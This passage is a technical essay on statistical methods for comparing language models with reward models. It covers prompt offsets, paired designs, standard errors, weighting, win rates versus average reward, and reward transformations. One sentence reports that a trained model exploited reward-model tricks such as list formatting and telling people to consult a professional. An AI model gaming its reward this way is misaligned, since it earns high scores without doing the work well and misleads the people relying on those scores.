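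*WildReward* (Peng, Qi et al., 2026) used the reactions of ordinary users instead of hired raters. The reactions came from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with language models, and a language model sorted users' follow-up messages by how satisfied the user seemed. In a sample of 10,000 of these messages, 82% gave no clear verdict on the response, 17% were negative and only 1% were positive. The researchers kept the unclear cases where they found implicit praise and discarded the other unclear cases. This left about 186,000 responses, each labeled as explicit rejection (1), error correction (2), positive engagement (3) or explicit satisfaction (4).

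One reward model predicts the probabilities that a label from 1 to 4 is above 1, above 2 and above 3. Its score is 1 plus the sum of these probabilities, which equals the expected label. A score near 3 is therefore meant to predict that the user will engage positively, whether the prompt is about SQL or travel.

To test this, Peng and colleagues took 948 held-out responses that users had received well or badly. They measured how often a well-received response outscored a badly received one, even when the two responded to different prompts. Their reward models did significantly better than several reward models trained on pairs. However, the test favours their models because the same procedure produced both the training and test labels. A reward model could also do well by recognizing the kinds of prompts that usually draw complaints, even if it judged responses poorly.

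User satisfaction can also differ from response quality, because users complain when a language model refuses a dangerous request, even if it was right to refuse. The researchers found and corrected 572 labels based on such complaints, about 0.3% of the dataset. On pairs where refusing was the right response, their smaller reward model's accuracy was 90% with the correction and 29% without it.

### Does the prompt level help in practice?

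*Poolwise* measures whether score differences between prompts are useful. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski pool the responses to many prompts, keep the 30% with the highest scores, and check how people rated those. A reward model with perfect pairwise accuracy could still do badly on this test if its offsets put responses to the wrong prompts in the top 30%.

Their main experiment used HelpSteer, in which people rated four responses to each prompt for helpfulness from 0 to 4. They trained reward models on the ratings for 5,239 prompts. The squared error over the responses to one prompt splits into two parts:

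mean of (r − h)² = error in the differences between responses + (mean score − mean rating)².

They trained three versions. The first used this loss unchanged. The second used the mean rating of another prompt, chosen at random, in the second part of the loss. The third dropped the second part, which left the prompt offset as unconstrained as it is under the Bradley-Terry loss. Everything else was the same, and they repeated each version with five random seeds at two sizes. They report results on 1,123 held-out prompts.

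| Parameters | Prompt means in training | Mean rating of kept responses | Pairwise accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion | Correct | 3.35 | 75.3% |
| 1.7 billion | Permuted | 3.23 | 74.7% |
| 1.7 billion | Omitted | 3.23 | 76.1% |
| 0.6 billion | Correct | 3.30 | 73.4% |
| 0.6 billion | Permuted | 3.18 | 73.7% |
| 0.6 billion | Omitted | 3.20 | 74.2% |

A random selection would have a mean rating of 2.85, and the best possible selection would have 3.81. Training with the correct prompt means raised the selection's mean rating by about 0.1 points over both alternatives, in every seed and at both sizes. The reward models trained without prompt means had the highest pairwise accuracy but selected worse responses than those trained with the correct means.

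A second experiment included a true Bradley-Terry reward model, trained on 6,667 pairs from HelpSteer2 and tested on HelpSteer. The 1.7-billion-parameter model kept responses with a mean rating of 3.04, compared with 3.22 for the reward model trained on ratings with correct means. Random selection gave 2.83, so the Bradley-Terry model achieved a little over half of the other model's improvement over random selection. When the two models only had to pick the best of four responses to each prompt, their results differed by 0.016 points, which could easily be chance. The Bradley-Terry model's weakness was therefore in comparing responses to different prompts.

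#### What happens when the offset is removed

The researchers then tried subtracting reference scores from the scores of six published reward models. Two small language models each wrote six references per prompt for 378 HelpSteer prompts. The mean rating of the kept responses fell for all six reward models, by between 0.07 and 0.33 points. If the prompt level were mostly noise, removing it should have improved the selection, or at least not made it worse.

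The three reward models trained on pairwise choices lost 0.33, 0.26 and 0.15 points. The three trained on ratings lost 0.15, 0.13 and 0.07. Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, the reward model from the demographic test, lost the most. Its raw scores improved on random selection by 0.45 points, and removing the offset eliminated about three quarters of that gain. If anything, removing the offset hurt the models trained on pairwise choices more, and their training put no constraint on the offset.

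Subtracting the reference scores replaced 23% to 50% of the kept responses and shifted the selection from prompts with highly rated responses towards prompts with poorly rated ones. This would be expected if the references also did badly on the harder prompts, since subtracting a lower reference score leaves every other response to that prompt with a higher adjusted score. When the researchers fitted the fraction of the reference mean to subtract to the data, the best fraction was zero for nearly every reward model.

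Using only the six references from Qwen3-1.7B instead of all twelve lowered the mean rating by a further 0.03 to 0.09 points.

Centring on references also selected worse responses in most other tests. On IFEval, where a program checks whether a response follows instructions such as a word limit, it lowered the pass rate of the kept responses by 6 to 11 percentage points for all six reward models. On news summaries, the kept responses contained less key content for five of the six models, clearly so for four. Centring also led to worse selections when two Claude language models rated the HelpSteer responses directly. WildReward's raw scores, which are supposed to be comparable across prompts, did no better. Its kept responses had a mean rating of 3.24, against 3.20 to 3.33 for the six reward models.

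### How a free offset can carry information

A prompt's average reward can be useful even though it doesn't affect the training loss, possibly because a reward model applies what it learns from one prompt to all the others. Suppose it has learned to give lower scores to responses that ignore part of the request. If every response to a complicated request leaves something out, they all score lower, and the prompt's low average correctly reflects those omissions.

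An arbitrary offset would have to come from features that both responses in a pair share, such as the topic of the prompt. When the score is a weighted sum of fixed features φ(x, y), the shared features cancel in the difference φ(x, y⁺) − φ(x, y⁻), so training never changes their weights. If those weights start near zero, the arbitrary part of the offset stays small. In practice, developers train the whole network, and the offset can drift as a side effect of other changes.

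Hasanaliyev and colleagues found that they could predict average reward from the prompt, and they speculate that there are two reasons. Training sets have many prompts but few responses to each, which may push a reward model towards a single scale because that makes it easier to generalize. Some responses, such as refusals, may also lose comparisons whatever the prompt, which would give different prompts a common low point.

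The offset may still not be useful. A reward model that favors irrelevant detail may score all responses higher on any prompt that invites detail, and the Bradley-Terry loss would not correct this.

Modrzejewski and Radzikowski estimated how much of the variation in scores lies between prompts rather than between responses to the same prompt. On HelpSteer2, the share was 34% to 64% for the six main reward models and about zero for human ratings of the same responses. The reward models' average scores differed a lot from prompt to prompt, even though the average human ratings differed no more than expected by chance.

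On HelpSteer, the share was 45% to 65% for the 18 scorers and 26% for human ratings. The human ratings are noisy because only one person rated each response. Correcting for the noise raises the human share to between 32% and 55%, depending on how reliable the raters were, so the reward models' share may be close to the human one.

It isn't clear why people's ratings vary between prompts in one dataset but not in HelpSteer2. The HelpSteer2 raters may have graded the two responses to a prompt against each other, which would remove any difference between prompts. But the datasets also used different raters and different language models, and the researchers could not separate these causes.

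A large share doesn't show whether the variation is useful, so they also compared each prompt's mean score with its mean human rating. They took the scores from one half of a prompt's responses and the ratings from the other half, so that the same responses wouldn't influence both. On HelpSteer the correlation was 0.22 to 0.31. Human ratings of the two halves correlated at only 0.38, so the reward models captured much of the difference between prompts that human ratings could consistently detect.

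On a set of Reddit posts, with readers' votes instead of ratings, the correlation was 0.00 to 0.09, although the votes for the two halves correlated at 0.54. Votes depend partly on how many people see a post, which a reward model has no information about. Even so, the prompt level was informative on one dataset and almost uninformative on another, and nothing in the reward models' scores indicated the difference.

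The *Poolwise* results have other limitations, which its authors list:

- The main centring results rest on 378 prompts. The tests on summaries and IFEval changed the topic, the source of the responses and the measure of quality all at once, so they can't show which of these matters.
- The references came from only three families of language models, and no set of references isolates a pure prompt offset.
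- The comparison versions reused the training settings of the version with correct means. In the HelpSteer2 experiment the researchers lost the weights of two sets of reward models. Retrained copies put the versions in the same order but agreed with the originals on only 81% to 85% of pairs.
- They found no difference between language models fine-tuned on responses selected with raw scores and with centred scores, so better selection has yet to produce a better language model.

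Keeping the top 30% of a pool also uses the scores differently from averaging them. One of their smaller experiments tested averages directly. They gave each of five language models one of four sets of prompts, chosen at random, and ranked the language models by average reward. They repeated this 20 times and compared each ranking with the one they got when all five responded to every prompt. Depending on the reward model, the ranking differed in between 0 and 12 of the 20 trials. Subtracting reference scores didn't clearly bring the rankings closer to those of a larger language model acting as judge. Giving every language model the same prompts removes this source of error.

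## Computing the average reward on a task

The company should therefore score A and B on the same prompts and average the differences, so that the prompt offsets cancel. This average depends on which prompts and responses were sampled, so it also needs a margin of error.

### The procedure

1. Write down what the task is and who will use the language model. A log of requests can give equal weight to each request or to each employee. The choice matters if one analyst sends 300 requests and most people send one.
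2. Draw n prompts at random from the task distribution Q.
3. Fix the system prompt (the standing instructions that come before each request), the maximum response length and the temperature, which controls how random the choice of words is. Use the settings the company will use in practice.
4. Have each language model write k responses to every prompt.
5. Score all the responses with the same reward model.
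6. For each prompt, average A's k scores, average B's k scores, and subtract. This gives a difference D_i for prompt i. If a response fails, run it again or give it a score fixed in advance.
7. Average the differences and compute their standard error.

The settings in step 3 can change the result a lot. Fradkin, Si and Zervas (2026), in *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses*, compared ten language models on 4,916 prompts from Chatbot Arena. Their first length limit, 1,500 tokens, cut off about one response in five. They raised the limit and regenerated those responses for nine of the models, but Grok 4 was no longer available. Grok 4 trailed Gemini 2.5 Pro by 0.41 points on prompts where its response had hit the limit, and by 0.18 points on 131 prompts of similar length where it had finished. Much of the 0.41-point gap may therefore come from the limit.

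Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, advises against lowering the temperature to get steadier scores. In one of his examples, a language model answers true-or-false questions, and its chance of being right is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across the questions. At temperature 0 it always gives its more likely answer, so it is always right on half the questions and always wrong on the other half. Repeating a question no longer changes the score, but the variance between questions triples, from 1/12 to 1/4. In another example, lowering the temperature changes the average score from 2/3 to 3/4.

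Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, points out that averaging over more prompts and responses reduces the effect of random variation between them, but not the effect of the temperature or the scoring method. A company that hasn't settled on a temperature would have to repeat the evaluation at each candidate setting and report how much the average reward changes.

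### The estimator and its variance

The estimate of one language model's average reward is

V̂(π) = (1/n) Σ_i (1/k) Σ_j r(x_i, y_ij),

where y_ij is its j-th response to prompt x_i. If the prompts are independent draws from Q, the variance of this estimate is

(σ_b² + σ_w²/k) / n.

The between-prompt variance σ_b² measures how much the mean reward varies across prompts, and the within-prompt variance σ_w² measures how much the reward varies across responses to the same prompt. The standard error is the square root of the whole expression. With a large sample, the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors gives a 95% interval.

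Extra prompts shrink both parts of the variance, while extra responses per prompt shrink only the second. With a fixed total of T = nk responses, the variance is (kσ_b² + σ_w²)/T, which is smallest at k = 1. *Language Model Maps for Prompt-Response Distributions via Log-Likelihood Vectors* (2026) derives this rule for a similar estimator, assuming new prompts take no effort to obtain. If obtaining a new prompt takes as much effort as generating c extra responses, the best k is about √(c·σ_w²/σ_b²).

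The same formulas apply to the differences D_i, where σ_b² is the variance of A's true lead across prompts and σ_w² is the sum of the two language models' within-prompt variances.

#### What pairing and extra responses gain

Fradkin and colleagues measured these variances by having nine language models respond five times to each of 497 prompts. They scored the responses with a formula that was fitted to Arena votes and uses features such as length and formatting, plus an accuracy rating from another language model. The formula is simpler than a neural reward model but uses the same Bradley-Terry scale.

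Differences between prompts that affected all the language models equally made up 44% of the variance in scores. Another 24% came from some language models doing better on particular prompts, 25% from differences between responses by one language model to one prompt, and only 7% from differences between the language models' overall averages. Pairing removes the 44%. For two typical language models, the figures imply these standard errors for the difference in average score:

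| Design | Responses per language model | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 500 prompts for A, 500 others for B | 500 | 0.068 |
| Same 500 prompts, one response each | 500 | 0.049 |
| Same 500 prompts, five responses each | 2,500 | 0.038 |
| Same 2,500 prompts, one response each | 2,500 | 0.022 |

Pairing cuts the variance by almost half without requiring extra responses. Sampling four more responses per prompt cuts it by a further 41%, whereas using the same number of extra responses on new prompts cuts it by 80%. But if writing a realistic prompt costs as much as 20 responses from each language model, the best number of responses per prompt, k, is about 5.

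Other evaluations show similar gains from pairing. Anthropic's *A statistical approach to model evaluations* (2024) reports correlations of 0.3 to 0.7 between leading language models' scores on the same questions. If the two models' scores have equal variance, pairing reduces the variance of the difference between their averages by 30% to 70%.

In *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, Wang (2025) found that within-prompt noise usually exceeds between-prompt noise in paired comparisons across many tests with right and wrong answers, so averaging several responses per prompt helps a lot. In an extreme case, which compared two versions of a language model trained from the same checkpoint, the within-prompt standard error was about six times the between-prompt one. Using five responses per prompt instead of one would then cut the variance by 78%, while using five times as many prompts would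 cut it by 80%. More prompts are still slightly better, but extra responses are the only option when a test has a fixed set of questions. Wang's data cover only correctness tests, so the balance may differ for reward models.

Extra responses matter more when the question is about a single prompt. In the data from Fradkin and colleagues, when one response was taken from each language model, the model with the highest-scoring response also had the best average over its other responses on only 69% of prompts. Hasanaliyev and colleagues needed a reliable mean for every prompt, which is a good reason to use 32 responses for each.

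### How many prompts the SQL example needs

A's scores minus B's on the four SQL prompts are 4, −1, −1 and −1. Their mean is 0.25 and their standard deviation is 2.5, so the standard error is 2.5/√4 = 1.25. The usual 95% interval runs from −2.2 to 2.7. It includes zero, so these scores are no evidence that either language model is better.

A second response from A to prompt 1 could reverse A's lead. If that response scored 1, A's mean on the prompt would fall to 3 and the average difference would fall to −0.25.

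Bringing the standard error down to 0.1 takes (2.5/0.1)² = 625 prompts. Even that may be too few to settle the question. If A's true lead is 0.25, an evaluation with 625 prompts has only about a 71% chance of producing an interval that excludes zero. Miller gives a formula for the number needed to reach a chosen chance. For 80% it is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 2.5² / 0.25² ≈ 785.

The paired calculation also keeps prompt offsets out of the margin of error. Treating A's and B's scores as if they came from separate sets of prompts gives a standard error of 1.18 on the original scores. With 3 subtracted from every score on the first two prompts, as before, it becomes 1.77. The paired standard error is 1.25 either way. (It happens to be larger than 1.18 because A and B do well on different prompts in this example.)

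All these calculations need a reliable estimate of the standard deviation, which four prompts can't provide. If a quarter of the task's prompts are like prompt 1 and the rest are like the other three, about a third of four-prompt samples would contain none like prompt 1. In those samples, every difference would be −1, the standard error would be zero, and B's lead would look certain. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, warn against these normal-approximation intervals when there are fewer than a few hundred data points. The 625 is therefore a rough planning figure, which the company should update after a pilot of perhaps 100 prompts.

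The calculation also assumes that the company cares about future requests like these four. NIST's *New Report: Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (2026) distinguishes performance on a fixed set of questions from performance on the wider population they represent. The interval for the fixed set is narrower because it includes only the within-prompt variance, so two language models can differ clearly on the set but not on the population. The wider interval is the right one for V(π), which is an average over the whole task distribution.

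### When the prompts don't match the task

Companies often have prompts from somewhere other than the task itself. If the available prompts follow a distribution P instead of Q, each prompt can get the weight w(x) = Q(x)/P(x), its share of the task divided by its share of the sample. The estimate becomes

Σ w_i D_i / Σ w_i.

In practice nobody knows these probabilities for individual prompts, so evaluators sort prompts into types and use each type's share.

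Suppose a company has 400 logged prompts, of which 320 look something up in one table and 80 join several tables. The analysts who will use the language model send equal numbers of each. Model A's average reward is 0.50 higher than the other model's on lookups and 0.75 lower on joins. Within each type, the per-prompt differences in reward have a standard deviation of 2.5.

| Type | Share of log | Share of task | Weight | A's lead |
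|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lookups | 80% | 50% | 0.625 | 0.50 |
| Joins | 20% | 50% | 2.5 | −0.75 |

The plain average favours A by 0.25, with an interval from about 0 to 0.50. The weighted average is −0.125, which favours B.

The weights also reduce precision, because joins now count for half the average, though there are only a quarter as many of them as lookups. The effective sample size, (Σw_i)²/Σw_i², is 400²/625 = 256, so the 400 prompts are about as informative as 256 drawn from the task itself. The standard error is 2.5/√256 = 0.16 and the interval runs from −0.43 to 0.18, so B's lead isn't clear either.

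Weighting by type assumes that the logged joins resemble the analysts' joins. It also changes the mean prompt offset, which affects a single language model's average but not the difference between A and B.

#### Rare and missing types

If only 4 of the 400 logged prompts were joins, each would get a weight of 50. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (Landesberg and Narayan, 2025) gives a lower bound on the standard error that depends on how much of the target and how much of the sample fall in a region. Here the bound is 0.5 × 2.5/√4 ≈ 0.63, however many lookups there are. The effective sample size falls to 16, which is a clear warning that the estimate is imprecise.

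If the sample has no joins at all, every lookup gets the same weight and the effective sample size is the full 400, so it no longer indicates a problem. The estimate puts A ahead by 0.50, but it covers only lookups, which are half the task. If A's lead on joins could be anything from −2 to 2, its lead on the whole task could be anything from −0.75 to 1.25. The company has to collect some joins or limit its conclusion to lookups.

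Landesberg and Narayan ran into the same problem with responses instead of prompts. They tried to evaluate several language model setups by reweighting responses logged from another setup. Adjusting the weights raised the effective sample size from under 1% of the sample to over 80%, but the method still picked the better of two setups only 47% of the time, no better than guessing. No weighting could fix this because the logged responses rarely resembled what the other setups would write.

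Weights are more useful when the evaluator plans for them. To check their accuracy ratings, Fradkin and colleagues oversampled comparisons with middling scores, which are the hardest to grade. They weighted each comparison by the number of comparisons in its category divided by the number sampled from it. For a task where joins are rare, the company could likewise draw 200 lookups and 200 joins. This would give a decent estimate for each type, and the weights would restore the task's actual proportions of lookups and joins.

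### Clustered prompts

The variance formula assumes independent prompts, but real prompts often come in groups. Twenty-five requests from one employee may all concern the same badly documented table, so a language model that misreads it fails on all of them. Miller's remedy is to add up the deviations within each group before squaring them:

SE² = (1/n²) Σ_c (Σ_{i in c} (D_i − D̄))²,

where c runs over the groups and D̄ is the average difference. If the deviations in a group tend to have the same sign, their sum is large and the standard error goes up.

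Miller computed both standard errors for Anthropic's language models on three tests. On DROP, which has many questions about each passage, the clustered standard error was 1.34 points and the ordinary one was 0.44. On MGSM, which includes each mathematics problem in several languages, the clustered error was 1.9 times as large as the ordinary one. On RACE-H, a reading test with only a few questions per passage, it was 10% larger.

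If prompts come in groups of equal size m, and differences within a group have a correlation of ρ, the variance of the average difference grows by a factor of about 1 + (m − 1)ρ. With 625 prompts from 25 employees and a correlation of 0.2, that factor is 5.8, and the standard error is 0.24 instead of 0.1. Adding a 26th employee would provide more information than adding another 25 prompts from the first.

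Anthropic recommends grouping by whatever the evaluator sampled at random. If a company picked employees at random and then took all their requests, each employee's requests form a group. The k responses to one prompt also form a group, so treating all nk scores as independent makes the confidence interval too narrow.

### Reporting by subgroup

The most useful result in the lookup example is the difference between lookups and joins, which can't be seen in the weighted average of −0.125. The interval for A's lead is 0.23 to 0.77 on lookups and −1.30 to −0.20 on joins. Each type has a clear winner even though the whole task doesn't, so the company might use A for lookups and B for joins.

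Real rankings also change with the type of prompt. In *Prompt-Dependent Ranking of Large Language Models with Uncertainty Quantification*, Avelar Menendez, Liu and Dai (2026) fitted scores that vary with prompt length to about 55,000 Arena votes and compared five language models. As prompts got longer, the order of the models changed and the uncertainty grew. Beyond a certain length, the data were no longer enough to rank several of them against each other.

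They build their rankings from confidence intervals for the differences between language models, because only differences determine the order. They also make the intervals wide enough to hold for all the comparisons at once. Without that adjustment, a company that compares two equally good language models on 20 types of prompt should expect one of its 95% intervals to exclude zero by chance.

### What the interval leaves out

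These intervals account for random variation in the sampled prompts and responses, but they are calculated as if the reward model were fixed and its scores correct. *Nonparametric LLM Evaluation from Preference Data* (Frauen, Deviyani and colleagues, 2026) explains that when evaluators average the predictions of a fitted preference model, the model's errors carry over into the average, and the usual interval may contain the true value less often than its stated confidence level.

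Landesberg and Narayan computed ordinary 95% confidence intervals from the raw scores of a cheap language model judge and treated ratings by a stronger model, GPT-5, as the truth. None of the intervals from 50 repetitions contained the true value. Their judge was not a Bradley-Terry reward model, and its scores weren't on the same scale as the ratings, but the intervals failed because they accounted only for sampling error.

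If the reward model overrates A's queries by 0.3 on average, perhaps because A adds friendly explanations, then a measured lead of 0.25 is actually a deficit of 0.05. The confidence interval runs from 0.05 to 0.45 with 625 prompts and from 0.20 to 0.30 with 10,000, so the extra prompts only make the wrong answer look more certain. Correcting the error requires human judgements of A's and B's own queries.

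## What a gap in average reward says about win rate

Suppose the company has tested enough prompts to be sure of A's lead of 0.25, and the reward model predicts people's choices perfectly. To find how often people would prefer A's queries, the company has to apply the Bradley-Terry rule to the gap on each prompt and then average the results. Applying the rule to the average lead gives σ(0.25) = 56%, which would be right if A led by 0.25 on every prompt, but in the SQL example A leads by 4 on one prompt and trails by 1 on the other three.

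| Prompt | A's score minus B's | Predicted chance that people prefer A |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 98.2% |
| 2 | −1 | 26.9% |
| 3 | −1 | 26.9% |
| 4 | −1 | 26.9% |
| Average | 0.25 | 44.7% |

People would choose B's queries 55.3% of the time, even though A has the higher average reward. The gap of 4 on one prompt outweighs the three gaps of −1 in the average. But A's win rate on that prompt is only 48 points above 50%, while its win rate on each of the other three is 23 points below.

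### Averaging log-odds or probabilities

The gap between two scores is the logarithm of the odds that people prefer one response to the other. The difference in average reward is therefore an average of log-odds, while the win rate is an average of probabilities. Frick and colleagues built a leaderboard that gives each language model a separate score on every prompt. They considered averaging those scores over a task, but noted that a language model can raise its average without becoming more likely to win, and that the average has no simple relationship with the win rate.

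*Preference learning made easy* (2025) treats win rate and the gap in average reward as members of one family. Each member is an average of h(p), where p is the probability that people prefer the language model's response to a chosen opponent's and h is an increasing function. If h leaves p unchanged, the average is the ordinary win rate. If h takes the log-odds of p and the Bradley-Terry model holds, the average is the language model's average reward minus the opponent's. The paper argues that only members of this family are grounded in preference data alone, but an evaluator still has to choose h.

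*Efficient Best-of-N policy evaluation for inference-time alignment* (2026) defines the ordinary win rate directly from the probability that people prefer one response to another. According to the paper, estimating it doesn't require the Bradley-Terry model, only data that cover the kinds of responses being compared.

The choice matters little when all the gaps are small. Between −1 and 1 the logistic function is nearly a straight line, so the win rate is 50% plus a quarter of the average gap, to within 2 percentage points. An average lead of 0.2 means a win rate of about 55%. The two averages also put the same language model ahead whenever the gaps are spread symmetrically around their mean. If A's gaps followed a normal distribution with a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of 2.5, A would win about 53% of the time, which is still a lead, though smaller than the 56% that a constant gap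 of 0.25 would give. The two averages can put different language models ahead only if the spread is lopsided, as it is when one model wins by a lot on a few prompts and loses narrowly on most.

The same thing can happen with different responses to one prompt. In an example from *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), the Bradley-Terry model holds exactly and three possible responses have scores of 0, 2.20 and 0.69. One language model writes the first response two-thirds of the time and the second the rest of the time, so its average reward is 0.73. Another always writes the third, so its average is 0.69. This model has the lower average but wins 50.5% of comparisons with the other, because two-thirds of those comparisons are against the first response, which it beats two times out of three.

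### Turning the win rate back into a score

A company can still get one score per language model that matches the win rate. Frick and colleagues do this by imagining infinitely many votes on the task, each made by drawing a prompt from Q and then drawing a winner using the probability for that prompt. They then fit an ordinary Bradley-Terry model, with one score per language model, to all the imagined votes.

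Nobody has to simulate the votes, because the loss is linear in their outcomes and each outcome can be replaced by its probability. Let p_i be the predicted chance that people prefer A on prompt i, let p̄ be the average of these chances, and let d be A's refitted lead. The loss is

L(d) = −(1/n) Σ_i [p_i log σ(d) + (1 − p_i) log σ(−d)] = −[p̄ log σ(d) + (1 − p̄) log σ(−d)].

Its derivative is σ(d) − p̄, which is zero when σ(d) = p̄. The refitted lead is therefore

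d = log(p̄ / (1 − p̄)).

In the SQL example, p̄ = 0.447 and d = log(0.447/0.553) = −0.21, so A trails by 0.21 in the refitted score even though it leads by 0.25 in average reward.

If each language model writes k responses to a prompt, p_i should be the average of σ(gap) over all k² pairs of responses. Averaging each language model's scores first and then applying σ once would reintroduce the same error on a smaller scale.

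With more than two language models, the fit satisfies a similar condition for each of them. In the version that Frick and colleagues derive for a newcomer facing opponents with known scores θ_a, who turn up with frequencies q_a, the newcomer's score θ solves

Σ_a q_a σ(θ − θ_a) = the newcomer's average win rate.

The score reproduces the average win rate against that mix of opponents, but not necessarily the win rate against any one of them. A different mix can give a different score.

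### Three targets and what each one measures

Frauen and colleagues describe three ways to summarize the probabilities that people prefer language model j to language model k on a prompt x. Each method uses these probabilities to score every language model on that prompt, then averages each model's scores over the task's prompts.

- The mean Bradley-Terry score averages r_j(x), the language model's score on each prompt, after shifting the scores on every prompt so that they sum to zero. It measures how far ahead a language model is on an average prompt, in log-odds. If each language model writes one response per prompt, it ranks them the same way as the average reward.
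- The Borda score is the average probability that people prefer the language model's response to another candidate's. It measures how often the language model would win against a randomly chosen rival.
- Rank centrality imagines a user who keeps switching language models. From language model j, the user moves to language model k with a probability proportional to the chance that people prefer k to j. The score is the share of time the user spends with each language model in the long run.

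In the version of rank centrality that Frauen and colleagues use, the user must switch candidates at every step. With only two candidates, the user alternates and spends half the time with each, however much better one is. The comparison therefore needs a third candidate, C, whose responses to the four SQL prompts score 3, 0, 1 and 2.

| Target | A | B | C | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean Bradley-Terry score | 0.25 | 0.00 | −0.25 | A, B, C |
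| Borda score | 52.1% | 56.5% | 41.3% | B, A, C |
| Rank centrality | 34.7% | 30.7% | 34.6% | A, C, B |

All three rows come from the same twelve scores. B has the best Borda score because it wins narrowly on three prompts out of four. It comes last on rank centrality because on prompt 1 the imagined user hardly ever stays with it, spending 11% of the time there, and its narrow wins elsewhere don't make up for that. (A's advantage over C on this measure is tiny.)

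Adding C also changes the refitted scores. If all pairs are compared equally often, A's refitted deficit against B shrinks from 0.21 to 0.12, although neither language model has changed and people would still prefer B's queries 55.3% of the time. One score per language model can't match all three pairwise win rates here, so the fit only approximates them.

Frauen and colleagues applied the three targets to Chatbot Arena votes on 32,980 prompts and 20 language models. The rankings mostly agreed with an earlier published one, but the Bradley-Terry ranking differed from it more than the Borda score and rank centrality rankings did. This confirms that the choice of target can change a ranking of real language models. It isn't evidence that the Borda score or rank centrality is more accurate, because the earlier ranking isn't a ground truth.

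If a company will give its staff either model A or model B, the direct win rate between the two seems the natural measure. The Borda score makes more sense if the company wants to rank many models. Rank centrality describes users who are free to switch between models, which staff with only one approved model can't do. The average reward remains useful if a large reward gap on a query reliably means that one response is much better, but people's choices between responses can't establish that on their own.

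### A guaranteed win rate from a large enough gap

Hasanaliyev and colleagues prove that a large enough lead in average reward on a prompt does guarantee frequent wins, if the rewards don't vary too much. The condition is that both language models' rewards on the prompt are sub-Gaussian with parameter s. Roughly, this means that extreme scores are no more common than under a normal distribution with standard deviation s. If language model 1 has the higher average reward, and the lead is g, then

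P(r(x, Y₁) > r(x, Y₀)) ≥ 1 − exp(−g² / (4s²)),

where Y₁ and Y₀ are independent responses from the two language models.

| Lead g | Guaranteed share of wins | Share if rewards are normal |
|---|---|---|
| s | 22% | 76% |
| 2s | 63% | 92% |
| 3s | 89% | 98% |

The guaranteed win rate exceeds 50% only when the lead is at least 1.67 times s. With a smaller lead, the guarantee doesn't establish which language model wins more often.

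Hasanaliyev and colleagues warn that average reward can mislead if a language model usually writes poor responses but occasionally writes a superb one. Suppose its responses score 0 nine times out of ten and 20 otherwise, while another model's always score 1. The first model has twice the average reward but loses 90% of the time. The theorem still holds, but s has to be so large that the guaranteed share of wins is close to zero.

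In this theorem, a response "wins" if the reward model scores it higher than the other response. People don't always choose the higher-scoring response, even if the Bradley-Terry model is exactly right. When the scores differ by 1, they choose it 73% of the time, so the win rate based on human choices can be closer to 50% than the win rate based on scores.

The theorem also covers only one prompt. The same reasoning extends to a whole task if the gaps across prompts are sub-Gaussian, but the resulting lower bound is very weak for the SQL example, where the spread of the gaps is much larger than their average. The lower bound on the share of prompts where A scores higher is less than 1%, while the true share is 25%.

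### Flattening large rewards

Another response to the problem is to change the rewards so that large ones count for less. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, do this for training. They call a response good if people would prefer it to a reference response, and replace the reward with the logarithm of the probability that it is good:

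u(x, y) = log σ(r(x, y) − r_ref(x)),

where r_ref(x) is the reference's score. Well below the reference, u rises one for one with the reward. Well above it, u levels off just under zero.

The formula follows from the usual RLHF objective, which penalises moving away from the starting language model π₀ with strength γ. The best solution gives each response a probability proportional to π₀(y|x)·exp(u/γ). If developers want the trained language model to favour responses in proportion to their chance of being good, then with γ = 1, exp(u) must equal that chance, so u must be the logarithm of that chance.

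If two responses beat the reference with probabilities of 99% and 99.9%, training with raw rewards and γ = 1 makes the model about 10 times as likely to produce the better one, relative to the other. With the transformed reward, the factor is 1.01. People would barely notice the difference between two responses that both beat a good reference nearly every time, and a reward model probably can't measure it.

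Wang and colleagues trained a small language model with raw and transformed rewards, using Anthropic's data on helpfulness and harmlessness. They judged the results with a larger reward model and a separate language model. The transformed reward gave higher win rates over the starting language model than the raw reward did at every penalty strength. It also produced fewer very low and very high scores. The language model trained with it relied less on tricks that the reward model scored highly, such as formatting responses as lists or telling people to consult a professional.

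The reference has to depend on the prompt. When the researchers used zero as the reference for every prompt, the results were worse than with raw rewards, as expected if prompts have different offsets. For harmlessness, they used variations on "I can't answer that" as the reference. For helpfulness, they sampled 64 responses from the starting language model and used the estimated 85th percentile of the scores for such responses.

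Evaluations can also use the transformation, but it changes what the average measures. Suppose a reference response scores 2 on each of the SQL prompts.

| Measure | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Average reward minus the reference's | 0.00 | −0.25 |
| Win rate against the reference | 46.0% | 44.2% |
| Average of log σ(r − r_ref) | −1.05 | −0.91 |

A wins slightly more often against the reference, although B beats A head to head. The transformed average puts B ahead because it penalizes bad responses heavily. A's response to prompt 2 has only a 12% chance of beating the reference, which contributes −2.13, while its excellent response to prompt 1 can't contribute more than 0. The transformed average may suit a company that cares most about avoiding bad responses, but it isn't a win rate, and a different reference could change the result.

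### When annotators disagree

So far we have assumed that the reward model predicts people's choices perfectly. Sometimes no Bradley-Terry model can, because the people whose choices make up the training data want different things.

Suppose 70% of annotators mildly prefer a query with comments explaining each step, with a gap of +1. The other 30% strongly prefer a query without comments, so their gap is −4. The mean gap is

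0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × (−4) = −0.5,

which favours leaving the comments out. But a reward model doesn't see who made each choice. It sees that annotators choose the commented query with probability

0.7 × σ(1) + 0.3 × σ(−4) = 0.517,

and the fitted gap is log(0.517/0.483) = +0.07. The reward model scores the commented query slightly higher.

The 51.7% figure is correct if the company wants to know how often a random annotator would choose the commented query. The mean of −0.5 might be closer if it wants to maximize total satisfaction, but only if a point represents the same amount of satisfaction in both groups. It may not, because gaps measure how consistently people choose rather than how much they care.

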